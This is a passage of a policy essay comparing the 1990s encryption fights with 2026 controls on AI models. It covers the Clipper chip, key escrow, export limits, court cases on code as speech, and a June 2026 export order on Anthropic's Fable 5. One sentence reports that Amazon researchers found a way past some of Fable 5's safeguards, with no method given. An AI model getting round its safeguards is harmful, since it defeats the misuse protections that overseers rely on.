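The case for a broad alliance would be stronger if a union or child-safety group gave up some of its demands to keep model testing in a bill. Leicht predicts that partners will drop the testing instead, and one episode supports him. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, helped defeat the moratorium on state laws in 2025. A year later, she was negotiating with the White House on a package that would block such laws for three years, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). In exchange, Congress would pass age-verification rules, the Kids Online Safety Act, and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people's voices and likenesses from AI copies. The trade, as Stan described it, did not include frontier safety. Blackburn is only one senator, though, and Congress has not passed the preemption.

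Bernie Sanders, by contrast, moved toward the safety advocates. In February 2026 he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, and by September he supported a ban, the safety advocates' most radical demand. More converts like him, particularly Republicans, would be evidence against Leicht's fear that larger causes absorb smaller ones.

The most useful evidence on the narrow bargain would come from the industry. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, made that call in November 2026. If groups like this support compulsory tests that a company can fail, and continue to after winning preemption, safety advocates will have a partner worth dealing with. The bargain is a bad one if these groups offer only voluntary standards in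 return for broad preemption.

The groups that rejected the June draft expected better terms later. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by mid-September there was almost no chance of a law before the midterms, and senators from the two parties still disagreed over how far a bill should go. Leicht had warned in 2025 that the politics would only get harder after the election, but in January 2026 advised in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* preparing for the months just after it, before the presidential primaries close the window again. The groups that waited will have been right if Congress passes compulsory testing in 2027 with a narrower limit on state laws than the June draft had, but Leicht's 2025 warning will have come true if it passes laws on children and data centres and nothing on frontier models.

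## How encryption controls were defeated in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Until the 1970s, almost no one but soldiers, spies and diplomats used strong encryption. In 1976 two American researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published a method called public-key cryptography, which gives each person a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to scramble a message, but only the owner's private key can unscramble it, so two strangers can write to each other in secret without meeting first to agree on a key. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away a program based on this method, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), and copies soon spread abroad over the internet.

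The spread of encryption alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the FBI, which taps telephones within the United States. In January 1991 Joe Biden, then a Democratic senator, added a passage to an anti-terrorism bill urging companies to ensure that the government could obtain the plain text of messages when the law allowed it. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history from the think tank New America, interprets this as a warning to the industry. The proposal failed in Congress, and the next attempt came from the White House.

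### The Clipper chip

Bill Clinton's administration announced the Clipper chip on 16 April 1993. The NSA had chosen a secret cipher for it, called Skipjack, which was stronger than most of what companies then sold. Manufacturers would put the chip in telephones, and the government would keep a copy of every chip's key, an arrangement known as key escrow. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published the outline of the system, which worked roughly like this:

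1. Each chip has its own permanent key. The government holds two components of that key, one at NIST and the other at the Treasury Department.
2. When two people start a call, their telephones agree on a temporary key, and Skipjack uses it to scramble their voices.
3. The chip also transmits a short block of data that contains the temporary key, locked with the chip's permanent key. It locks the whole block again with a "family key" that all the chips share.
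4. An agent with a court order records the call and opens the block with the family key, which shows which chip sent it. The agent then obtains both components, combines them into the chip's permanent key, and uses that to recover the temporary key and listen to the call.

Splitting each Clipper key between two offices protected callers if one office was corrupt. Each component was as long as the 80-bit key itself (a string of 80 ones and zeros), and it took both to work out the key, so one component alone revealed nothing about it. If the government had instead cut the key in half, an official with one half would have had only 40 bits left to guess.

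The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented the Clipper chip as a way to preserve the police's existing power to tap telephones. Police already needed legal authority, normally a court order, for a wiretap, and they would need the same authority to get the keys to decrypt a call.

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, became the chip's best-known academic defender. She led a panel that examined Skipjack for the government and found no significant weakness. In a *Newsday* article reprinted by the mailing list PRIVACY Forum (1994), she pointed out that the Constitution does not give anyone absolute privacy from a court-ordered search. Police installed only 846 wiretaps in 1992, but she credited wiretaps with stopping a Chicago street gang from shooting down an airliner for the Libyan government. She argued that court-ordered wiretaps would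 be useless if everyone used encryption that the police could not read.

Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief counsel, argued in *Wired* magazine that some critics trusted neither the escrow agents, the courts nor anybody else, and so wanted to make wiretapping impossible no matter who won elections. He called this "romantic high-tech anarchism", in a passage quoted in *Clipper (The Escrowed Encryption Standard)* (Abelson, Fischer and Costello, 2005), written for an MIT course. The government was also concerned about foreign intelligence, since the NSA would learn less if American companies sold unbreakable encryption products around the world. Officials could say little about this in public. Denning thought people who had not seen the classified evidence should be cautious about judging the policy.

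Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA public-key system, wrote back to Denning. He guessed that Clipper would yield at most ten successful wiretaps a year, because criminals could easily use other encryption. He wrote that a warrant lets the police try to get into a house, but nobody has to deposit a front-door key with the government beforehand. He added that Denning might trust the officials she had met but could not vouch for their successors, and that secret evidence was a poor basis for a policy meant to last decades.

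NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) estimated that the escrow system would cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. By Rivest's guess, that came to at least $1.6 million per successful wiretap. Denning could have answered that saving one airliner was worth far more. The dispute therefore depended mostly on whether criminals would use the chip.

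### A voluntary chip

Officials said nobody would have to use Clipper, but they hoped to make it so cheap and common that people would use it without thinking. The Justice Department ordered $8 million worth of Clipper devices, and the White House (1993) directed the Attorney General to pay for such purchases from a fund of forfeited assets. *Who Should Keep the Keys?* (Elmer-DeWitt, 1994), an article in *Time*, described this as a marketing approach in which the government would use its buying power to lower the chip's price and its export rules to hold back rival products. Anyone who bought a different system might then own "an untappable phone but no one to call".

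Senator Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, doubted that a sophisticated criminal would choose the one code the government held the keys to. Denning replied that the men who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 had been foolish enough to return to the company that rented them the truck. She was probably right that Clipper would catch a few careless criminals, but the most dangerous ones had good alternatives, including PGP.

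The government's own experts agreed with the critics. In August 1995 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, published FBI documents it had obtained through a freedom of information request. The FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department had concluded in a February 1993 briefing, two months before the announcement, that such schemes would work only if every encryption product included them, which would require legislation (EPIC 1995). Yet in May 1994 a senior Justice Department official told senators that the administration had "absolutely no intention" of making private users adopt a particular kind of encryption (EPIC 1995).

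The briefing shows what the agencies thought they needed, but it does not prove that Clinton had decided on a ban. The White House had left room for restrictions in 1993, when it declined to say that every American was entitled to unbreakable encryption. But the documents made later promises hard to believe, and Abelson and his co-authors thought the resulting distrust still affected the debate years later.

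### Who opposed it, and how many

NIST asked for public comments in July 1993 and received 320. Only two were favourable, according to Kehl and colleagues. But 225 of the 298 comments from industry and individuals came through the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which collected them by email. More than 80% of those 298 repeated the EFF's points. Denning observed that a few hundred people, most of them sending the same letter, were hardly overwhelming opposition in a country of 250 million.

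A petition organised by Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) had more than 25,000 signatures by late February 1994 and eventually passed 50,000, a huge number for the internet at the time. In March, *Time* and CNN published a poll of 1,000 Americans. Two-thirds thought protecting the privacy of telephone calls was more important than preserving police wiretaps, and 80% opposed the Clipper chip after pollsters told them about it.

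The poll is better evidence of general opinion than the comments or the petition because its respondents had not volunteered, but it doesn't show that many of them cared much. Lauren Weinstein, who moderated PRIVACY Forum and disliked Clipper, suspected that a public frightened of crime might even vote to ban all encryption without escrow. It helped Clipper's opponents that hardly anyone outside the government was demanding the chip.

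They wanted different things:

- Computer companies wanted to sell products abroad, and foreign customers would not buy telephones that American agencies could tap. In 1993, 26 of the largest companies, including Apple, IBM and Hewlett-Packard, criticised the plan through their trade association. AT&T was one of them, although it had agreed to put Clipper in its own telephones.
- Civil liberties groups such as the EFF and CPSR wanted to limit government surveillance. CPSR also objected that the NSA had designed a civilian standard in secret.
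- The cypherpunks wanted encryption that no government could control. They planned a boycott of AT&T.
- Conservatives distrusted federal power. The *700 Club*, the evangelical broadcaster Pat Robertson's television programme, warned viewers about the chip in October 1993, according to an archive kept by the EFF. Conservative newspaper columnists opposed it too.
- In Congress, Democrats such as Leahy, John Kerry and Ed Markey were among the early critics. Maria Cantwell, a representative from Washington, Microsoft's home state, introduced a bill to loosen export controls. Two Republican senators later became prominent opponents of escrow. Conrad Burns of Montana wanted to leave decisions about encryption to business, and John Ashcroft of Missouri called real-time government access to online communications an "Orwellian capability".

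Some of these people objected more to Clipper than to the idea of escrow. Walker (1994), an industry witness, testified against Clipper and strict export controls while serving on a government working group looking for other forms of escrow.

The administration heard these objections but went ahead, as the White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) announced on 4 February. NIST adopted Clipper as a federal standard five days later. It told commenters who feared for their rights that they were raising policy questions outside the scope of a technical standard.

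In mid-1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, revealed a flaw in the Clipper chip that let users keep its encryption while blocking the government's access. Kehl and colleagues call this the final blow to Clipper, though the chip already had few willing buyers. By July Vice President Al Gore was backing away from the chip in a letter to Cantwell that favoured software-based escrow.

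### The wiretap law that passed

That same year the FBI won a different fight. Telephone companies were switching to digital systems, and the bureau feared it would be unable to tap them. A draft bill of February 1994 would have required the companies to keep their networks tappable, with fines of up to $10,000 a day.

In *High-Tech Government Snooping*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (1994) objected to the cost, citing an industry estimate that the companies would have to spend between $180 million and $1.8 billion. He also complained that the FBI spoke of numerous convictions made possible only by wiretaps but would not name a single defendant. Congress nevertheless passed a revised bill, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), and Clinton signed it in October. Leahy, who had strongly criticised Clipper, sponsored it in the Senate.

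Law enforcement had to make large concessions on encryption. Under CALEA, a telephone company must be able to give the police access to a customer's calls when the police have legal authority. The company has to decrypt those calls only if it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt them. It may also sell encryption without keeping a key, and its customers may use any encryption they like. Congress also strengthened some privacy protections, exempted information services such as email, and authorised $500 million to help pay for changes to existing equipment.

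The FBI secured its access to the telephone network, but Congress refused to guarantee that the bureau could decipher the calls it intercepted. The compromise divided groups that had fought Clipper together. The EFF helped negotiate the text, while EPIC campaigned against the bill.

CALEA was probably easier to pass than a Clipper mandate because it applied to a few heavily regulated companies that already helped the police with wiretaps. These companies could not lose customers to foreign networks by complying, and Congress offered them money. Makers of encryption software had foreign rivals and received no such offer.

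### Escrow in software

After Clipper, the administration tried to persuade companies to build escrow into their own products. Under its 1995 and 1996 proposals, government-approved private agents would hold the keys. Companies that took part could export stronger encryption, at first with keys of up to 64 bits. Opponents called these schemes "Clipper II" and "Clipper III", and Burns dismissed Clipper III as "a swing and a miss".

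Experts were almost as hostile. In 1996 a National Research Council panel recommended that the law leave Americans free to make, sell and use any encryption at home. It also found that people could debate the policy reasonably without classified information, which weakened Denning's appeal for caution. The next year a group that included Diffie, Rivest, Blaze and Schneier examined what law enforcement was asking for and concluded that key recovery systems are inherently less secure, more expensive and harder to use. A store of keys is an obvious target, and the agents who run it have to answer police requests quickly while turning away impostors.

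Escrow also needed foreign governments to cooperate, because otherwise buyers could choose products from countries without it. In 1997 the United States asked the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, to endorse escrow, but the organization declined. The European Commission rejected the idea later that year.

Some officials still wanted a ban. EPIC's *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s* lists a 1995 bill from Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and a 1996 Justice Department draft. The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told senators that encryption without key recovery would "devastate our ability to fight crime and terrorism". Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, proposed a ban and claimed that technology companies supported her, but 26 chief executives then wrote to contradict her. Both parties were divided over whether to restrict encryption.

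### Export limits and key length

Export controls were the government's strongest means of restricting encryption. Until 1996 it classed encryption products as munitions, so companies needed a State Department licence to sell them abroad. The department generally refused licences for software with keys longer than 40 bits, though it was more lenient about products that protected financial data.

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys. A computer that could try every 40-bit key in a day would need about 179 years to try every 56-bit key.

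These rules applied to exports, but they also weakened encryption at home. Netscape made one version of its web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for everyone else. The stronger version was so much trouble to get that most Americans used the weaker one. Many smaller companies could not afford to make two versions.

The computer industry argued that it was losing the market to foreign companies because of the controls. A 1998 study by the Economic Strategy Institute projected losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years, though the wide range shows how rough the estimate was. Researchers at George Washington University produced firmer evidence in June 1999, when they counted more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries. On average, these products were about as good as American ones. It became increasingly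 hard for the NSA to claim that the controls prevented the spread of strong encryption, though it could still say that they delayed it.

The administration gave way in stages:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October–November 1996 | Gore announced looser rules, and Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's controls |
| September 1998 | Companies could export 56-bit products without a licence or a plan for key recovery, and banks and health services could receive stronger ones |
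| September 1999 | The White House promised to remove almost all limits on retail products, whatever their key length |
| January 2000 | New rules let companies export encryption of any strength to most private buyers, and largely freed publicly available source code |

The 1996 offer still required escrow, since companies could export medium-strength products only if they arranged to escrow the keys within two years, as the EFF noted. The 1998 concession was also limited, because it freed a level of encryption that a well-funded attacker could already break. That July, the EFF had used a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in under three days. Even in 2000, the government kept restrictions on sales to sanctioned countries and to some foreign government buyers.

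### What the courts decided

Three people challenged the export rules in court as violations of free speech. They argued that source code, the text programmers write to create software, is a form of expression, and that the government may not require a licence to publish it. The results were mixed, and no court gave a final ruling on whether the controls were constitutional.

In 1994 Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography* and a floppy disk containing the source code printed in it. The department allowed the book but required a licence for the disk. A federal judge dismissed his lawsuit in 1996. The appeals court sent the case back the following year because responsibility for the rules had moved to the Commerce Department, and Karn never won a ruling in the case.

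Daniel J. Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A district judge held in 1996 that source code was speech, and then that the export licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before publication. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed, two to one. But the court withdrew that opinion in September so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and a district court dismissed what was left of the case in 2003. The panel's famous opinion is therefore not binding precedent.

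Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. He lost in the district court in 1998, but the Sixth Circuit reversed in April 2000 and held that the First Amendment protects source code. That ruling still stands. However, the court did not strike down the export controls. It sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new rules, and recognised that the government's interests could sometimes outweigh the programmer's right to speak.

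The Justice Department also investigated Zimmermann for three years because PGP had reached foreigners, and dropped the matter in 1996 without charging him. These cases made the rules costly and embarrassing to defend. The Ninth Circuit's opinion may have added to the pressure in the summer of 1999, since the court had not yet withdrawn it.

### The bill that never became law

Robert Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican, introduced the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act in March 1996. It would have guaranteed Americans the right to use and sell encryption, prevented the government from requiring escrow, and removed most export limits. The 1999 version had 258 sponsors among the House's 435 members.

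Congress never passed Goodlatte's bill. Several committees had a say over it, and in 1997 the House Intelligence Committee replaced its text with a version that would have required encryption products sold in the United States to allow law enforcement access, the opposite of what Goodlatte wanted. Later versions also never reached a vote of the full House. Burns's similar Senate bill, the Pro-CODE Act, did not become law either.

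The coalition against encryption controls blocked compulsory escrow but failed to enact a law of its own, although it had an agreed text and the support of a majority of the House. On 16 September 1999 the White House gave way and announced that it would loosen the controls, despite objections from the Justice Department, the FBI and the intelligence agencies. The *New York Times* called the decision a "surprise victory" for the controls' opponents.

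It is hard to say which pressure mattered most. The SAFE Act may have persuaded the White House to relax the controls before Congress forced it to, and Gore said as early as October 1996 that his plan met many of the aims of the bills then pending. By 1999 he was also running for president and had good reason to want the technology industry's support. The growth of foreign products would have made the controls less useful whatever Congress and the courts did. Because the victory came through regulations, a later administration could have tightened them again without asking Congress, but none has restored the old limits on retail encryption.

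### Did the right side win?

Kehl and colleagues regard the outcome as a victory for liberty, security and the economy. Industry and civil liberties groups got "virtually everything for which they had asked", they write, and later events proved them right. Encryption now protects online banking, medical records, tax returns and private conversations. The controls were still making people less safe in 2015, fifteen years after the government had abandoned them. Researchers found that year that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the weak "export-grade" keys of the 1990s, because they still contained the old code.

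This is strong evidence that weakening encryption does lasting harm, but weaker evidence that ending the controls created the internet economy. American companies could already use strong encryption at home, so Amazon and eBay were able to start in the mid-1990s, while the export limits were in force. Kehl and her co-authors wrote in 2015 to oppose new demands for government access, and they do not try to estimate how many investigations or how much foreign intelligence the agencies lost.

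Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, accepts that the end of the controls was an important win. But in *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* (2024), a speech to security researchers, she argues that campaigners treated encryption as if it were privacy and saw only the government as a threat. In 1997 the Clinton administration published a framework for online commerce that endorsed advertising as a source of revenue and put no limits on how companies could watch their customers. Companies quickly adopted the encryption that protected credit card payments, but the large email providers left out tools like PGP that would have kept messages private from the providers themselves.

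Whittaker's example is Jessica Burgess, a Nebraska mother who went to prison after helping her daughter obtain an abortion. Meta had given the police their unencrypted Facebook messages, which became key evidence. The law allowed but did not require Meta to encrypt the messages so that it could not read them.

A 1994 remark by Weinstein supports her. While his readers argued over Clipper, he noted that they cared more about scrambled telephones, which most people would probably never use, than about companies passing on their customers' personal data, which affected nearly everyone. Messages about commercial misuse of data drew little response.

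Whittaker goes further and says that the crypto wars traded privacy for encryption and led to "an age of mass corporate surveillance". Bernstein, whose lawsuit she describes as partly performance art, questioned that claim in a blog post in October 2024. He was right to question it, because the link between encryption and corporate surveillance is weak. Advertisers could track people across the web without strong encryption, and for years they did so mostly over unencrypted connections. If the government had kept its export controls, companies could still have collected data under the 1997 framework, and their customers would have had less protection from everyone else.

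Whittaker's best argument for a connection between encryption and commercial tracking is that encryption made online commerce safe enough to grow, and commerce then paid for the tracking. That may be partly true, but it doesn't follow that privacy would have fared better without encryption. She also suspects that the security agencies gave up control of encryption because they expected to get the data from companies instead. Edward Snowden's leaks showed in 2013 that the NSA later worked with companies to obtain data and weaken products, but Whittaker admits she has no hard proof of a deliberate exchange.

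Whittaker is nevertheless right that a ban on government interference puts no duty on companies. The coalition could hardly have demanded one in the 1990s without losing its business members, who wanted the freedom to sell encryption and did not want rules about the data they collected.

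## Whether the encryption lessons apply to AI

When the US government put export controls on two of Anthropic's AI models in June 2026, the EFF objected much as it had objected to the 1990s encryption controls. It argued that "code is speech" and that keeping useful software from people doesn't make them safer.

How well the comparison works depends on what the government is trying to control. Hosted models run on servers belonging to the developer or a cloud company, which answer users' requests. For other models, the developer releases the weights as a file, which other people then store on their own computers. Both kinds of model need specialised chips, which a government can try to control instead.

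### Copying and creating

| | Copying it | Creating it | Where a government can step in | Supply from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption software in the 1990s | Almost free | Within reach of one skilled programmer | Almost nowhere once the code is public | More than 500 foreign companies by 1999 |
| Released weights | Almost free, though the largest models need expensive machines | Takes a well-funded laboratory and many chips | At the developer, before release | Strong Chinese models, free to download |
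| Hosted models | Users never receive the file | Takes a well-funded laboratory and many chips | At the developer or its servers, at any time | Chinese services, and open models that anyone can host |
| Chips | Takes an advanced factory | Takes years of design and an advanced factory | At designers, factories and borders | Chinese chips, weaker than Nvidia's best |

Released weights are the closest match to encryption software, because a government can't get either back once the file is public. But weights are much harder to create. In the 1990s a programmer abroad could read about a good cipher in a textbook and write a working program, whereas nobody can build a frontier model just by reading a paper. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the biggest technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure at roughly $725 billion for 2026.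 That pays for far more than training new models, but it helps explain why so few organisations make them. Washington can find the American ones and deal with them before they publish anything, but it could never have found everyone able to write an encryption program.

Rivals can partly copy a hosted model by sending it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Distillation is slower than downloading a file and usually produces a worse copy, and the developer can watch for it.

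### Who is at risk and who objects

Strong encryption can help a criminal hide a plan but not carry it out. An AI model that is good at finding software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who use them to break in. Whether defenders or attackers gain more probably depends on the kind of threat. Companies can often patch a flaw within days, while a vaccine against a new virus takes much longer to develop and distribute.

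The main technical lesson of the 1990s was that deliberately weakening encryption makes every user less secure. That lesson doesn't apply to the safeguards on a hosted model. When Anthropic tightened the safeguards on its Fable 5 model in June, it accepted that the model would block more harmless requests, as *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Programmers got less help from the model as a result, but their data did not become easier to steal.

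The AI industry is also less united. The largest computer companies criticised the Clipper chip together. Anthropic, however, says the government should be able to block unsafe AI releases. A report by Amazon's researchers led to the June controls, although Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. A campaign against AI controls therefore can't count on the business support that the encryption campaign had.

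Public fear is also different, and it gives politicians who want to restrict AI an easier case to make than Clipper's defenders had. Clipper's defenders asked people to worry about criminals who might use encryption, but most people worried more about wiretaps. In 2026, AI companies themselves warned about what they were building, and the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

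### The 2025 rule on weights

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control the export of model weights. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, with the threshold set at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. The rule also limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy.

The officials who wrote the rule were trying to keep secret weights from leaving the country. They exempted published weights, the kind of release that most resembles PGP. They also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have shortened the list of controlled models.

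Companies never had to comply with the rule. Two days before the 15 May 2025 deadline, Donald Trump's Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the policy as non-enforcement. The rule was too short-lived to provide any evidence about whether such controls work.

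### Are weights speech?

People who publish model weights can argue from the encryption cases that weights are also speech. The judges who sided with Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger treated source code as speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a public comment warning that courts might see export controls on published weights as a similar threat to scientific discussion.

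The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2024) disagrees in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. He prints the source code for a toy model next to a sample of its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert can't read the weights, and a real model has billions of them. People share weights mainly so a computer can run the model.

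He borrows an example from another scholar, Orin Kerr. Letting someone take a new padlock apart may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. If it did, robbing a bank would also be speech, because it shows how to rob one.

Rozenshtein allows some exceptions, such as someone publishing weights as a protest against regulation. A government that cut off all access to a model might also violate users' rights, much as it would by banning a video game. But even a court that accepts that weights are speech may still restrict their distribution. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order was aimed at what the program did.

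He is mostly right about how people use weights, but he goes too far in saying they function "solely" as instructions to machines. Some researchers study weights to learn how a model works, and he concedes that computational analysis can reveal something about them. A court might protect a university that released a small model for such research but not a company that released a product.

A February 2026 ruling points in the same direction, although it concerned guns. New Jersey had made it a crime to send unlicensed residents the files for printing a firearm. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, that the First Amendment covers some code but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". Defense Distributed lost because it had not said enough about what its files expressed.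 An AI developer in the same position would need evidence that its model weights communicated something to people.

Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) nevertheless said the decision improved technology companies' chances, because the judges agreed that code can be speech. Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) have asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". The US Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November and lists no decision on whether to hear the case.

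Anthropic won a free speech case in August 2026, but on different grounds. When it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, the administration declared the company a supply chain risk. The US District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) that this was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The ruling protects what Anthropic said about its models, but the court did not decide whether the models themselves are speech. The ruling could still help a developer with evidence that an export order was being used as punishment.

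Developers may not need constitutional protection while the current regulations last, because the regulations exempt software that is already widely available. But the Commerce Department could rewrite that exemption.

### The June 2026 export order

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners working on cyber defence. The government then learned that Amazon's researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards.

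On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone within hours.

The two sides disagree about how serious the weakness was. David Sacks, who defended the order, said that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the order was a last resort. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the weakness was narrow and that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. It later reported that several less capable models, including one from Moonshot, could match what Fable 5 had done. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that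 finding, but it also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

The department had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it needs a licence. Officials had often sent such letters to stop sales of chip technology to China, as Just Security notes. This one relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown:

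- A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.
- A regulation covers exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. It was an odd basis for an order that applied to every foreigner, Canadians included.

Using a hosted model also probably does not count as an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. But Fable 5 users receive only answers, not the weights or the source code. The department itself had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under the law, which suggests that members thought existing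 law did not cover it.

The government's best reply is probably that giving foreigners access to a model may amount to releasing it if they can rebuild it from its answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the deemed-export rule doesn't apply to compiled software, even though skilled people can reverse-engineer it into something like the source code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that the government could instead treat particular dangerous answers as controlled technology. That might justify blocking those answers, but the order covered the models as a whole.

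These doubts did little to help Anthropic in June. Bernstein and Junger fought the encryption controls in court for years, but a company cannot wait that long when its main product becomes illegal to offer the same day. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology firm with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the order a week later.

### Who objected, and on what terms it ended

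The order's critics were nearly as varied as Clipper's. More than 100 security researchers said it was hindering defensive work, according to Cyber Security News (2026), and some European politicians said it proved that Europe needed its own AI. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether other models had the same abilities and whether the department had skipped a public notice procedure that the 2018 act requires.

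Most of these critics wanted some controls. Ted Lieu, who signed the House letter, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with the Republican Nathaniel Moran a month later (DW, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026). Anthropic also accepts a power to block releases if a statute sets fair and open procedures.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

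The department relaxed the order on 26 June, when it let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and lifted it from both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day. In return for the lifting of the order, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on how it releases future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

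The order most resembles key escrow in its duty to report. A company that hosts a model can usually read what its customers type, and Anthropic had already begun to keep Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to catch misuse. If the company holds conversations in readable form, the government doesn't need a copy of anyone's key. Anthropic can report an attack without handing over other people's messages, but Clipper's opponents would have wanted that limit written into law.

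### What the order achieved

Graylin and Rosenwasser see the episode as proof that such controls fail. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model anyone could download, and advertised it as free of borders. A Japanese laboratory promoted its model as free from the risk of export controls. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. They conclude that Washington taught foreign customers not to depend on American AI.

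Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Z.ai could not have trained a model overnight, so the order could only have affected when and how the company advertised it. Most of the growth on OpenRouter must have come before the order, which was less than three weeks old when they wrote, and low prices could explain much of that growth. The loss of trust is more plausible, but measuring it will take longer than a few weeks.

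The order switched off a hosted model almost at once, whereas the government never recalled a single copy of PGP. Other companies noticed what happened to Anthropic. At the government's request, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, though Sam Altman said the process wasn't "optimal". Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate with the voluntary testing scheme Trump set up on 2 June.

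A developer can switch off a model only if it controls the servers the model runs on. In its August ruling, the court found that Anthropic has no access to its models once they are running in a national security system. Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses them, and it can enforce its restrictions only through the contract. A shutdown law aimed at developers would miss these models unless it also covered whoever runs them.

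A government can therefore hold back an American model until somebody has tested it, provided that the model is hosted. But if the aim is to deny foreigners an ability that they can also get from a downloadable model, the order suggests that controls won't work for long and may send customers to competitors. Many safety advocates mainly want the power to delay a release. As open models improve, using that power will drive away more users, because those who lose a model for a few weeks will have better alternatives.

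The order was also badly designed for its stated purpose. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite estimates that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad. Not all of them are foreign nationals under the export rules, which don't count citizens or permanent residents as foreign. But Rozenshtein points out that a ban on foreign employees could lock out some of the people needed to fix the problem.

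### Chips that report where they are

Clipper was also a chip, but people who disliked it could install encryption software instead. Software cannot replace the processors in a data centre, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. This is why many people who doubt that governments can control software still expect chip controls to work.

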